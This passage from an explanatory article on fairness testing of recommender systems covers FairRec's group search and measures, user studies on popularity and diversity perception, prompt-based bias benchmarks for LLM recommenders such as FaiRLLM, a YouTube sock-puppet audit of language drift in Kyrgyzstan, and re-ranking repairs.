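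An outside tester may be limited to far fewer recommendation lists, for example because a service charges for every query. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and the tester can request 10,000 lists. Testing ten people from each group would give very rough averages. The tester could instead start with five people per group, pick the 100 groups with the lowest averages, and use the remaining 5,000 lists to test 50 new people from each. Using only the new people for the final averages prevents bad luck in the first stage from making a group look worse served than it is. The tester would still miss a badly served group if the first five people tested happened to get good recommendations.

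A search also becomes more useful when groups can overlap, as in the original TestSGD. A tester might want the worst-served group of any kind, whether it is "women", "retired women" or "retired women in small cities". BlackFriday's six attributes produce 38,015 such groups, and each user belongs to 63 of them. A single pass still takes only about 371,000 additions for each measure, but with 20 attributes each user would belong to more than a million groups.

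The program can use the minimum group size to shorten this search without missing any eligible group. If a data set has fewer than 260 Norwegians aged 30, for example, the program can skip every narrower group of Norwegians aged 30, since none of them can be large enough.

Allowing a group to combine any values of an attribute increases the number of groups much further. The 21 MovieLens occupations alone can form more than two million sets, such as "farmers, lawyers and students". Testing them all would take a long time. A search might find an extreme set quickly, but with so many sets, some would have very low averages by chance alone. It is better to decide in advance which occupations belong together, which usually leaves few enough groups to test them all.

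## What popularity and diversity show that accuracy does not

Two groups can get equally accurate recommendations and still get very different lists. In this invented example, each viewer gets a list of five films. The film they watch next is second on the list for 40% of younger viewers and 40% of older viewers, and missing for everyone else. A film's popularity is the share of all users who have watched it. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group has the same popularity and diversity scores.

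| | Younger viewers | Older viewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Popularity of the films in the history | 10% | 2% | |
| Popularity of the recommended films | 11% | 11% | |
| Popularity mismatch | 1 point | 9 points | 8 points |
| Diversity of the history | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Diversity of the list | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each film has one genre. A younger viewer's list has two dramas, two comedies and a western, so two of its ten pairs share a genre. An older viewer's list has four thrillers and a comedy, so six of its ten pairs do. Older viewers are used to varied, little-known films, but the service mostly offers them famous thrillers.

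MRR misses this because it depends only on where one film appears, while the other two measures take all five films into account.

### How FairRec's results change with the measure

Guo and colleagues' results show how often the measures disagree about real models. The table gives the model with the smallest gap between groups, according to the test of every group:

| | AUC | MRR | NDCG | Popularity alignment | Diversity |
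|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | DeepFM | Wide&Deep | Wide&Deep | Wide&Deep | FGCNN |
| LFM360K | DeepFM | Wide&Deep | Wide&Deep and DeepFM | DCN | Wide&Deep |
| BlackFriday | FGCNN | DeepFM | DeepFM | DeepFM | DCN |
| Amazon | FGCNN | DCN | DCN | DeepFM | DCN |

On every data set, which model is fairest depends on the measure. On BlackFriday, DeepFM has the smallest popularity gap of the four models, 0.0591, and the largest AUC gap, 0.2823. On MovieLens, it has the smallest AUC gap, 0.2341, and the largest MRR gap, 0.6226, even though AUC and MRR both measure recommendation quality. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide which measures matter for their application.

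The conclusion is sensible, but the rankings behind it are fragile. TestSGD leaves out more of the small groups, and its results for BlackFriday put DeepFM in a different place:

| Smallest group included | AUC gap, DeepFM | AUC gap, other models | Popularity gap, DeepFM | Popularity gap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people | 0.2823 | 0.2441 to 0.2777 | 0.0591 | 0.0627 to 0.0725 |
| 12 people | 0.2245 | 0.1710 to 0.2242 | 0.0414 | 0.0392 to 0.0458 |
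| 30 people | 0.0143 | 0.0105 to 0.0253 | 0.0077 | 0.0047 to 0.0063 |

When only groups of at least 30 are counted, DeepFM has the largest popularity gap instead of the smallest, and its AUC gap is the second smallest. FairRec's search also reverses the AUC result, because it found only 83% of DeepFM's true gap and so made DeepFM look like the fairest of the four models by AUC.

### Correlations based on four models

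Guo and colleagues also calculated how the gaps on different measures correlate across the four models. They report that on all four data sets, models with a larger MRR gap tended to have a smaller AUC gap and a larger NDCG gap. The popularity gap generally correlated negatively with the AUC gap, and the diversity gap sometimes correlated positively with the gaps in recommendation quality.

Recalculating the correlations from the published gaps, using the test of every group, gives these figures:

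| Gaps compared | MovieLens | LFM360K | BlackFriday | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and MRR | −0.34 | 0.49 | −0.97 | −0.08 |
| MRR and NDCG | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| AUC and popularity | 0.42 | −0.06 | −0.99 | −0.57 |
| AUC and diversity | −0.75 | −0.06 | −0.59 | −0.57 |
| MRR and diversity | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The correlation between AUC and MRR is positive on LFM360K, which contradicts the paper's text. Using the gaps from FairRec's own search doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the correlation is then positive on MovieLens and BlackFriday.

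Four models are far too few to establish a relationship between two measures. If the measures were unrelated and their values followed a bell curve, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely with four points. Half would be above 0.5 or below −0.5, and only those above 0.95 or below −0.95 would be statistically significant. Five measures and four data sets give 40 correlations, so about two would be that strong by chance. Only MRR and NDCG have a strong correlation with the same sign in all four data sets, and both depend on where the held-back item appears in the top five.

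Guo and colleagues correlated gaps between groups, which don't show how good or how varied the lists are. So the correlations also can't support their suggestions that matching users' popularity preferences better may reduce performance and that more diverse recommendations don't have to.

Studies that compare the scores themselves find more agreement between measures. *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2023) groups users in three domains by their interest in popular items. Accuracy was generally lower where the popularity and genres of the recommendations differed more from those in users' histories. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* reports that women on MovieLens had a higher popularity lift and a greater genre mismatch than men. In these cases, measuring popularity adds a possible explanation for a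 problem that other measures also reveal.

The agreement does not hold in Kowald's Last.fm results, where the group with the least accurate predictions had the lowest popularity lift. A tester who used lift as a substitute for accuracy would have misidentified the group with the least accurate predictions.

### Why accuracy favours popular items

An accuracy test can count only items that people have already found, and people find popular items more easily, which can distort a comparison between groups. For example, two groups of viewers would each enjoy 20 films, and everyone has come across 80% of the hits they would enjoy but only 10% of the obscure films.

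| | Mainstream group | Niche group |
|---|---|---|
| Hits they would enjoy | 18 | 2 |
| Obscure films they would enjoy | 2 | 18 |
| Hits on record, on average | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Obscure films on record, on average | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Hits as a share of what they would enjoy | 90% | 10% |
| Hits as a share of the record | 99% | 47% |

If the test holds back a random film from each record, 47% of the niche group's test films are hits. A recommender that shows only hits could do well in almost half of the tests for people who mostly want something else. A recommender would get no credit for suggesting any of the 16 obscure films that a typical member would love but has never come across. The niche group also has only 3.4 recorded films per person, against 14.6 in the mainstream group, so the tester has less evidence for judging that group's recommendations.

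Popularity alignment shares part of this weakness because it uses the same records. A list in which 47% of the films are hits would match the niche group's history perfectly, although 10% would match the members' real taste, so the measured mismatch is too small. Intra-list diversity avoids the problem because it doesn't use the history.

Poor service can even raise a group's accuracy score. Neophytou and colleagues describe a study of search engines in which the least satisfied users could have the highest measured quality, because they had stopped using the search engine for everyday needs and returned only with very easy queries. Neophytou and colleagues suspect something similar on Last.fm, where the least active listeners got better recommendations than slightly more active ones. Disappointed listeners may have kept using the service only for mainstream music. But new users also name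 a few favourite artists when they join, which could make early predictions unusually easy, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

The effect of niche taste on accuracy also differs between services. Neophytou and colleagues gave each user a "pop-index", the largest p for which p% of the user's items have also attracted p% of the other users. On MovieLens, people with a higher index got better recommendations. On Last.fm, listeners with very mainstream or very unusual tastes did better than those in between. The researchers suggest that listeners with unusual tastes may have done well because the system could recommend artists they had played before. This is hard to reconcile with their test, which held back whole artists, so none of the correct answers were in the user's training history.

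People who leave a service are missing from later tests, which can make the service look better than it was. *Stay or Stray* (2026) examines about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Users who left had tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, which the paper interprets as a sign of niche taste. Those clicks could also mean that the system ranked familiar music badly, and the pattern doesn't prove that poor recommendations made anyone leave.

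### Do listeners notice a popularity mismatch?

A measured gap matters more if people can perceive it. In *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues, 2023), 56 people with Last.fm histories each judged five personalised lists of ten tracks. They saw only titles and artists and did not have to listen. Three lists came from algorithms described earlier, and two contained the most or least popular tracks from the person's favourite genres. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5:

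| Source of the list | Matches my preferences | Many popular items | Many unpopular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.34 |
| ItemKNN | 3.98 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| Variational autoencoder | 3.82 | 4.30 | 1.95 |
| Most popular in favourite genres | 3.77 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Least popular in favourite genres | 2.54 | 2.09 | 3.82 |

Participants clearly noticed that the autoencoder recommended more popular items than SLIM and ItemKNN did, but they didn't rate its lists as a significantly worse match for their preferences.

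The researchers also calculated how much each list's mix of popular, average and unpopular tracks differed from the mix in the person's history. This mismatch had a correlation of 0.44 with agreement that the list contained many popular items, 0.32 with the number of tracks the person marked as too popular or too unpopular for their taste, and only 0.03 with agreement that the list matched their preferences.

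These correlations come from 35 participants and four of the algorithms, because the calculation required people to recognise at least half of the tracks on each list, which excluded the least popular lists. The study therefore offers little evidence about recommendations that are too obscure, and its correlation of −0.10 with the statement about unpopular items doesn't show that people fail to notice such items.

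In an earlier study by Ferwerda and colleagues, 170 participants rarely noticed popularity bias in music recommendations. Lesota and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that people perceive the bias better when they can compare a list with their own taste.

### Does the mismatch make people less satisfied?

Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, gave each of 40 Spotify users three lists of 25 recommended songs. The users listened to the recommendations and chose five songs from each list for a personal playlist. One list came from a standard algorithm, another matched the popularity of the songs in the user's profile, and the third strongly favoured little-known songs.

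| | Little-known songs | Popularity mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Users' profiles | 36% | |
| Standard list | 0% | 0.25 |
| List matched to the profile | 28% | 0.01 |
| List favouring little-known songs | 81% | 0.22 |

Almost eliminating the mismatch made no detectable difference to how popular or familiar the songs seemed to participants, or to how satisfied they were. The list of mostly little-known songs did seem less popular and less familiar to them, although its mismatch score was close to the standard list's. The score doesn't reflect the direction of the mismatch, so a list that was too popular and one that was too obscure received almost equally bad scores.

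Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three lists. The researchers' analysis suggests that unfamiliar songs directly lowered the perceived quality of the recommendations, but also raised it by giving people a stronger sense of discovering music. Ludewig and Jannach (2019), in *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station*, found a similar tension. Simple methods, which often chose fairly popular tracks, matched or exceeded a complex neural network and Spotify's recommendations in perceived quality, but could leave listeners with less sense of discovery.

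The lack of a difference in satisfaction is weak evidence that popularity alignment doesn't matter. The main test treated 120 listening sessions as if they came from 120 different people, and would reliably detect only differences of well over half a standard deviation. The system was also matching unusual profiles, which another recommender had largely created. Spotify supplied only each person's top 50 songs, so Ungruh and colleagues used Spotify's recommendations to expand the profiles to an average of 1,122 songs. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, reviews this study alongside Lesota and colleagues' work and calls for larger studies.

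In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested a method for reducing popularity bias on a live service for almost four months. The method reduced the bias while maintaining users' interest and engagement. An average over a large user base can still hide a benefit or loss for a small group.

### Do people perceive diversity as the formulas do?

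Computed diversity is also only loosely related to the diversity people perceive. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, showed people several lists of eight films or books side by side and asked them to rank the lists by how diverse they seemed. The researchers generated the lists from each participant's stated preferences and varied both the diversity measure and how strongly it influenced the selection.

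People usually recognised large differences in computed diversity, but small ones were much harder to see. Even in the clearest cases, their judgments often differed from the computed scores. They found lists more diverse when the measure used genres or descriptions than when it used patterns in people's ratings. This favours comparing item features, as FairRec does, over measuring distances between vectors learned from ratings. However, participants had more trouble distinguishing levels of diversification when the measure used genres.

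Jannach, Jesse and Bauer reached a similar conclusion in research with more than 500 participants. Intra-list similarity can be a good proxy for what people perceive, depending on how it is calculated, so testers need to check it for each application. A tester could show users pairs of real lists and ask which is more varied. If users can't tell a list that scores 0.80 from one that scores 0.78, a gap of 0.02 between groups probably has little effect on how varied the service seems.

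Diversity can also affect satisfaction in ways that accuracy does not measure. In *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don't we?*, Robinson concludes from several user studies that accuracy does not capture how satisfied people are with a whole list. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, cites a film study in which more diverse lists increased satisfaction, but too many unfamiliar films could reduce it. It also describes a large study of online shopping in which serendipity, or pleasant surprise, mattered more than diversity or novelty alone. A group can therefore have the most diverse lists by FairRec's measure without being the most satisfied.

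### Worse service or different taste?

Differences in taste between demographic groups affect the three kinds of gap unequally. FairRec's popularity measure adjusts for each user's history, but its diversity measure does not. Its recommendation quality measure adjusts partly, because it tests whether the system predicts an item each user chose. However, popular items are easier to predict, which can favor groups that prefer them.

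One can argue that gaps in popularity and diversity often need no correction. People want different things, and in the user studies average satisfaction changed little when the popularity of the recommended items changed. On this view, a tester should care most about recommendation quality, which depends on what people chose.

However, studies with 40 or 56 participants are too small to compare demographic groups. People can also be satisfied with a list because they don't know what it leaves out. A job seeker who sees only familiar, widely advertised vacancies may be satisfied with them and still miss a better job.

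Data on each group's taste can rule out some explanations. Neophytou and colleagues' Last.fm figures allow a rough check:

| | Pop-index of 8 or more | In the most active of seven usage bands |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 11% |
| Men | 54% | 16% |
| Aged 18 or under | 62% | 17% |
| Aged 34 or over | 44% | 9% |

Older listeners had less mainstream tastes and used the service less, so both factors could contribute to their lower recommendation quality. Women's recommendations were less accurate than men's even though their tastes were somewhat more mainstream, so niche taste can't easily explain that gap, but lower activity might. Earlier recommendations may have shaped the tastes that the service recorded.

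Clicks on ordinary recommendation lists aren't enough to answer the question, because they partly reflect what the system offered. In Ungruh and colleagues' study, people tended to choose popular songs from lists with more popular music and little-known songs from lists with less of it.

A better test is to offer every group the same mix of famous and little-known films. The operator could occasionally show each viewer ten films from genres they like, five of each kind, in random order. If little-known films make up 10% of older viewers' usual lists but 60% of their choices from the mixed list, the usual lists probably contain too many famous films for them. If they choose little-known films only 10% of the time, their usual lists may reflect their taste.

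People's first choices may still favour familiar titles, so the operator should let them watch a preview and later ask whether they enjoyed the film. It should also contact people who have stopped using the service.

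## Testing by changing who the user appears to be

Female and male users also differ in their histories, activity and tastes, so it is hard to find the cause of a gap in their recommendations. A tester can instead keep one user's history fixed, change only the gender or age given to the recommender, and compare the two lists of recommendations. Any systematic difference must then come from the changed attribute.

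This method works with any recommender that takes demographic data as input. With the networks in the FairRec experiments, for example, a tester could switch a user's recorded gender, score the same candidates again and check how far the held-back film moves in the ranking. Researchers have mostly used the method on language models, where they only need to add a word to the prompt. On live platforms, they can simulate users with automated accounts.

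### Sensitivity and quality

Switching an attribute measures how sensitive the recommender is to it. Comparing real users measures how well the system serves them. The results can point in opposite directions, as with these two invented film services:

| | Films that change when the tester switches a user's gender | NDCG, real women | NDCG, real men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
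| Service B | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Service A ignores gender but predicts poorly from the kinds of history women tend to have. Service B uses gender and serves women and men equally well. A tester who only switched the user's gender would report a problem with B and miss the one with A.

In *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) used data from real MovieLens users to compare how well BIGRec, a recommender built on a fine-tuned language model, worked for women and men. The hit rate, the share of users whose list contains the right item, differed markedly between the two groups. Viewing histories also contain clues to gender, so women could still get worse recommendations even if the list stays the same when the stated gender changes.

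The two tests work well together. If real women get worse recommendations but switching the gender input has no effect, the developer can examine the users' histories instead.

### The FaiRLLM procedure

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, introduced FaiRLLM, a benchmark for language models that recommend songs and films. It works as follows:

1. A neutral prompt tells the model that the user is a fan of a particular singer or film director and asks for 20 titles.
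2. A second prompt adds one attribute, so that "a fan" becomes, for example, "a female fan" or "an African fan".
3. The tester measures how similar the second list is to the neutral one.
4. The tester repeats this for 500 singers and 500 directors and averages the similarity for each value of the attribute.

The main measure is again Jaccard similarity, here the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on either.

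Zhang and colleagues summarise the averages in two ways. If Sim(a) is the average similarity for the attribute value a, then:

SNSR = highest Sim(a) − lowest Sim(a)

SNSV = standard deviation of Sim(a) over all values of the attribute

SNSR, the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range, is the same kind of score as FairRec's largest gap. The V in SNSV stands for variance, but the formula gives a standard deviation.

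Suppose the neutral prompt returns songs A, B, C, D and E:

| Prompt | List | Jaccard similarity to the neutral list |
|---|---|---|
| Female fan | A, B, C, F, G | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Male fan | A, B, C, D, F | 4/6 = 0.67 |

SNSR is 0.24 and SNSV is 0.12.

Another measure, PRAG*, accounts for the order of the titles. It is the share of title pairs on the new list in which the higher title also appears on the neutral list and ranks above the other title there. A title missing from the neutral list counts as ranking last. The woman's list scores 0.9, and the man's scores the maximum of 1 even though one of his songs has changed.

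### What the neutral list represents

People often don't mention their race or religion when they ask for a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model may then favour some groups by default. If the neutral list is close to the list for an American fan and far from the list for an African fan, a person who doesn't say which they are gets recommendations that suit Americans. They call the group whose lists are least similar to the neutral ones "disadvantaged".

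This argument assumes that the list for "an African fan" is closer to what African fans want. That list may instead reflect a stereotype, in which case the neutral list would serve them better. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness in Large Language Model Recommender* makes the related point that the choice of reference list affects what looks fair.

Equal similarity to the neutral list can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the neutral list has ten romances and ten action films. The model gives a woman the same ten romances plus ten other romances, and gives a man the same ten action films plus ten other action films. Each list shares ten films with the neutral list, so SNSR is zero, yet the two lists have no film in common. Comparing them directly would reveal this.

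### ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on eight attributes, with its randomness turned down to zero. Since newer models have replaced that version, the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for the values of each attribute whose lists were most and least like the neutral list:

| Attribute | Films: most similar | Films: least similar | Films: SNSR | Music: most similar | Music: least similar | Music: SNSR |
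|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.5733 | 0.3803 | 0.1931 | 0.7922 | 0.7447 | 0.0475 |
| Race | 0.4908 | 0.3250 | 0.1658 | 0.7541 | 0.7368 | 0.0173 |
| Gender | 0.5451 | 0.4586 | 0.0865 | 0.7797 | 0.7620 | 0.0177 |
| Religion | 0.4057 | 0.3405 | 0.0651 | 0.7057 | 0.6503 | 0.0554 |
| Age | 0.5410 | 0.5123 | 0.0288 | 0.7877 | 0.7738 | 0.0139 |

The differences were much larger for films than for music. With lists of 20, the film scores correspond to roughly 14 shared films for one gender and between 12 and 13 for another. The music scores for gender differ by only about a fifth of a song. SNSR tends to be larger for attributes with many values, such as country, just as FairRec's largest gap tends to grow with the number of groups.

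The pattern for continents was fairly robust. Misspelling "African" as "Afrian" or "Africcan" still produced lists less similar to the neutral list than those produced by misspelling "American". With Chinese prompts, the lists for African and Asian fans were also less similar to the neutral list than those for American fans.

However, the experiment didn't control for the effect of adding any word to the prompt. Even for the gender value with the most similar lists, ChatGPT replaced about six of the 20 films, and some of that change may have come from the rewording alone. A tester could check this by adding an irrelevant word, such as "left-handed". If ChatGPT also replaces six films for "a left-handed fan", most of the change has little to do with gender.

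### When a different list is just as good

A changed list may suit the user as well as the original, or better. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that FaiRLLM treats every change as a sign of bias, although some changes may be useful personalisation. Each prompt in their test describes a real user's favourite genres and ten items from that user's history, with or without the user's gender, age group or both. The model recommends ten items for each prompt. The tester then removes every item that the user did not choose in a later test period and compares what remains of the two lists.

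This is a clear improvement in principle, because it ties the comparison to what the person liked. But Deldjoo and Di Noia still compare the shortened lists by Jaccard similarity, which doesn't measure whether the recommendations got better or worse. Here are three invented cases for a user who later watched films X, Y and Z:

| Liked films on the neutral list | Liked films when the prompt states gender | Change in liked films | Jaccard similarity |
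|---|---|---|---|
| X | X, Y, Z | +2 | 0.33 |
| X, Y, Z | X | −2 | 0.33 |
| X, Y | Y, Z | 0 | 0.33 |

A large improvement, a large loss and no change in quality all get the same score. It would be simpler to count the liked films on each list, or calculate NDCG, and compare the change for women with the change for men.

Deldjoo and Di Noia tested 150 MovieLens users and a similar number from Last.fm. They chose the ten past items at random, by highest rating or by most recent date. These are the MovieLens results for prompts that state gender:

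| Films in the profile | Comparison | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | whole lists | 0.1680 | 0.1670 | 0.0010 |
| Random | liked films only | 0.0313 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| Highest-rated | whole lists | 0.6760 | 0.6125 | 0.0635 |
| Highest-rated | liked films only | 0.0681 | 0.0529 | 0.0152 |
| Most recent | whole lists | 0.6344 | 0.5920 | 0.0424 |
| Most recent | liked films only | 0.0461 | 0.0375 | 0.0086 |

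The paper describes the gaps based on liked films as consistently 3 to 10 times smaller, but for random profiles the gap is 21 times larger. For the other profiles, the gap is 4 to 5 times smaller but the scores are 10 to 16 times smaller, so the gap is larger relative to the scores. The scores are probably so low because many lists contained no liked films, which leaves nothing to compare.

The whole-list similarity for random profiles is also suspiciously low, possibly because the program drew a new random set of films for each prompt. The test would then have changed the user's apparent history along with the gender, and the similarity score would reflect both changes.

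Deldjoo and Di Noia report that stating gender and age together produced the largest gaps. With highest-rated profiles and whole lists, the gap between the six combined groups was 0.1288, compared with 0.0635 for gender alone and 0.0793 for age alone. But the published scores fit a sample of 109 men and 41 women, with only seven users in the group of teenage girls and eight in the oldest group of women. Chance could easily produce a larger gap between such small groups.

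The choice of comparison also changed which language model looked fairer. When the researchers compared whole lists, GPT-3.5 seemed more consistent than the newer model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. However, a model can be consistent by giving everyone the same poor recommendations. When the researchers compared only the items users liked, the newer model generally had smaller gaps.

### Tests since then

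The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) sorts fairness tests for language-model recommenders into four families. One consists of attribute-swapping tests like FaiRLLM, and another consists of tests like CFaiRLLM that also consider what users prefer. A third covers tests for particular uses, such as whether a job recommender treats equally qualified people alike. The fourth covers fairness to items and their providers.

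The survey recommends attribute-swapping mainly when a tester has no reliable data on what users like. The method needs few resources and directly measures how sensitive the model is to the prompt. Tests based on users' preferences are more informative about their welfare, but they depend on good estimates of those preferences.

Ma and colleagues also criticise studies that run each prompt only once, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two runs of the same neutral prompt share 14 of 20 films, a Jaccard similarity of 0.54. If the list for "a female fan" also has a similarity of 0.54 to a neutral list, that is no evidence that gender matters. A tester should run each prompt several times and compare the change caused by the attribute with the variation between runs of the same prompt.

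Models can also infer demographic attributes from a user's name, occupation or writing style. A test that only adds "female" or "male" misses these effects, so a tester could vary the user's first name as well. Most of the evidence comes from English prompts, though Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study suggesting that the disparities can persist in other languages.

The survey lists several attribute-swapping studies from 2025 and 2026, but their tasks, data and prompts differ too much for it to combine the results. It therefore does not show whether newer models react less to demographic attributes than ChatGPT did in 2023. In *Stairway to Fairness*, adding attributes to the prompts of four open models usually made little difference to recommendation quality, but that result doesn't show how much the lists changed. Sending the original FaiRLLM prompts to a current model would allow a more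 direct comparison.

### Prompts about personality

*PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) changed the user's apparent personality instead of a demographic attribute. One prompt was neutral and asked ChatGPT or DeepSeek for 15 popular films or pieces of music for a general audience. The other described the user's personality, for example as an introvert who likes thoughtful, emotional stories. Sah inferred the personalities from users' preferred genres.

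The study measured diversity by the entropy of each list. It measured demographic disparity as the difference between groups in the probability of receiving a recommendation. Both increased in all four comparisons:

| Model and data | Disparity, neutral prompt | Disparity, personality prompt | Diversity, neutral prompt | Diversity, personality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, MovieLens | 0.679 | 0.825 | 0.033 | 0.310 |
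| DeepSeek, MovieLens | 0.237 | 0.726 | 0.475 | 0.968 |
| ChatGPT, Last.fm | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.045 | 0.289 |
| DeepSeek, Last.fm | 0.255 | 0.711 | 0.502 | 0.932 |

It makes sense that variety within lists and differences between groups can rise together. If everyone gets the same five superhero films, the lists have little variety and don't differ between groups. Personalised lists can be more varied and also differ more between groups. That difference is not necessarily unfair, because a recommender is supposed to give people different things.

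The numbers are weak evidence. Sah used only five user profiles for each data set. The personality prompts also left out the request for popular titles, which could explain much of the increase in diversity. The neutral prompt is the same for everyone, so its lists should differ between groups only by chance, and a disparity of 0.679 is hard to explain. The paper's text describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer to demographic groups, but DeepSeek has the better published scores.

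### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Outsiders usually can't edit a platform's user records, but they can create fake users. In a sock-puppet audit, a program opens the site in a browser, watches or clicks on chosen items and records what the platform recommends. The tester doesn't need the platform's cooperation or any real person's data, which is especially useful for studying children.

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov et al., 2026) used this method in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents worry that YouTube leads their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families, the researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. The children may have chosen the Russian videos themselves, so the audit tested what YouTube recommended.

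The researchers created four kinds of simulated viewer: a child or an adult who watches videos in either Kyrgyz or Russian. They took popular search terms from Google Trends, which has a separate category for children's interests, and used the search results to choose ten videos for each kind of viewer. Each simulated viewer did the following:

1. It watched the ten videos in random order, for about five minutes each.
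2. It browsed for eight steps, either choosing a recommended video or returning to the homepage.
3. It recorded the top six recommendations at each step.

The study ran between 41 and 47 trials for each kind of viewer and collected 10,741 different videos. Students in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, identified the languages in all of them.

Simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps, and simulated children who had watched Russian videos got mostly Russian ones. But recommendations for children who had watched Kyrgyz videos soon shifted away from Kyrgyz. Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step. By the eighth step, the odds that a recommendation was in English were 1.75 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz (95% interval 1.14 to 2.69), and videos without any words were also more common than Kyrgyz ones.

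A shortage of Kyrgyz videos for children is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of them.

Searches showed a similar difference. The researchers entered 59 terms that interest children and 85 that interest adults, in their original form and in Kyrgyz and Russian translations. The odds of a Russian result were 1.51 times as high for the children's terms as for the adults' terms. One reason may be that names such as Minecraft and Harry Potter are spelled the same in both languages. For such terms, the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one.

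Escher and colleagues also simulated a family sharing a device. The program played ten Kyrgyz videos aimed at adults, paused for five minutes and then played ten children's videos. This increased the share of Kyrgyz recommendations at every step, even when the children's videos were in Russian. Many of the most frequent recommendations were Kyrgyz films that could appeal to both adults and children.

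### What simulated accounts leave out

The researchers signalled age to YouTube only through the videos each simulated viewer watched, because an earlier audit had found that stating an age in the account settings had no significant effect. The comparison between "children" and "adults" is therefore between viewers of children's videos and viewers of videos made for adults. An adult who enjoys cartoons might get the same recommendations as a child.

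The program also picked recommendations at random, unlike a real viewer. A Kyrgyz-speaking child might keep choosing Kyrgyz videos and so receive more of them, or might prefer the Russian ones, which would speed up the drift. Parents reported that their children spent at least two to three hours a day online, so a real viewing history is much longer than ten videos.

The audit can't measure recommendation quality, because a program has no preferences and there is no held-back item to predict. Counting language made sense here because the researchers already knew from families that language mattered to them. The same approach worked less well in Algeria, where the team expected French content but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran.

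The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The published model appears to treat every recommendation as independent, but recommendations within a browsing session depend on the same history and on earlier clicks. Treating each trial as one observation would be safer.

To separate age from viewing history, a tester could create four kinds of account on a platform that lets users state their age:

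| | Watches cartoons | Watches news |
|---|---|---|
| States an age of 18 | account type 1 | account type 2 |
| States an age of 60 | account type 3 | account type 4 |

Comparing accounts in the same column shows the effect of stated age, and comparing accounts in the same row shows the effect of what they watch. Running many identical accounts of each type at the same time would show how much recommendations vary by chance. To find out whether real older users get worse recommendations, the tester would still need their histories and choices, for example from volunteers.

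## Using the results to change the recommendations

Once a test has identified badly served groups, engineers can change the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. They can also change the training itself, for example by adding one of Yao and Huang's unfairness measures to the error that the model minimises. A third option is to re-rank the model's finished lists, which usually requires the least computation because it needs no retraining. Guo and colleagues chose re-ranking to find out whether FairRec's results are useful for fixing the recommendations.

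### How re-ranking works

A re-ranker combines the model's score for each item with a second score for whatever the engineer wants to improve. To make lists more varied, it could work like this:

1. The model scores the candidates as usual, and the re-ranker keeps more of them than will fit on the list.
2. The re-ranker puts the highest-scoring item first.
3. For each further place, it gives a bonus to every remaining item whose genre is not yet on the list, and picks the item with the highest total.
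4. It stops when the list is full.

Here is an invented example with a list of three films and a bonus of 0.20:

| Film | Predicted chance of a click | Total for second place | Total for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller A | 0.90 | already first | already first |
| Thriller B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Thriller C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Comedy D | 0.70 | 0.90 | already second |
| Western E | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

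The user gets A, D and B instead of three thrillers. Intra-list diversity rises from 0 to 0.67, while the expected number of clicks falls from 2.55 to 2.45. A larger bonus would increase variety further but also lose more clicks.

The re-ranker can repair popularity alignment in the same way, by adding a bonus for items about as popular as those in the user's history. Recommendation quality is harder to improve, because the model has already sorted the items by its best estimate of what the user will choose. To improve it, the re-ranker needs information the model failed to use, such as evidence in the training data that older women choose documentaries more often than the model predicts.

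### FairRec's repair trial

Guo and colleagues selected the 10% of groups with the worst results and re-ranked their lists. They did this separately for MRR, NDCG, diversity and popularity alignment, on the MovieLens and Amazon data. These are the MRR results for MovieLens:

| Model | Worst groups, before | Worst groups, after | Change | Largest gap, before | Largest gap, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
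| Wide&Deep | 0.1786 | 0.3208 | +80% | 0.4603 | 0.3805 | −17% |
| DeepFM | 0.1783 | 0.3352 | +88% | 0.5772 | 0.3959 | −31% |
| DCN | 0.1824 | 0.3480 | +91% | 0.5121 | 0.3825 | −25% |
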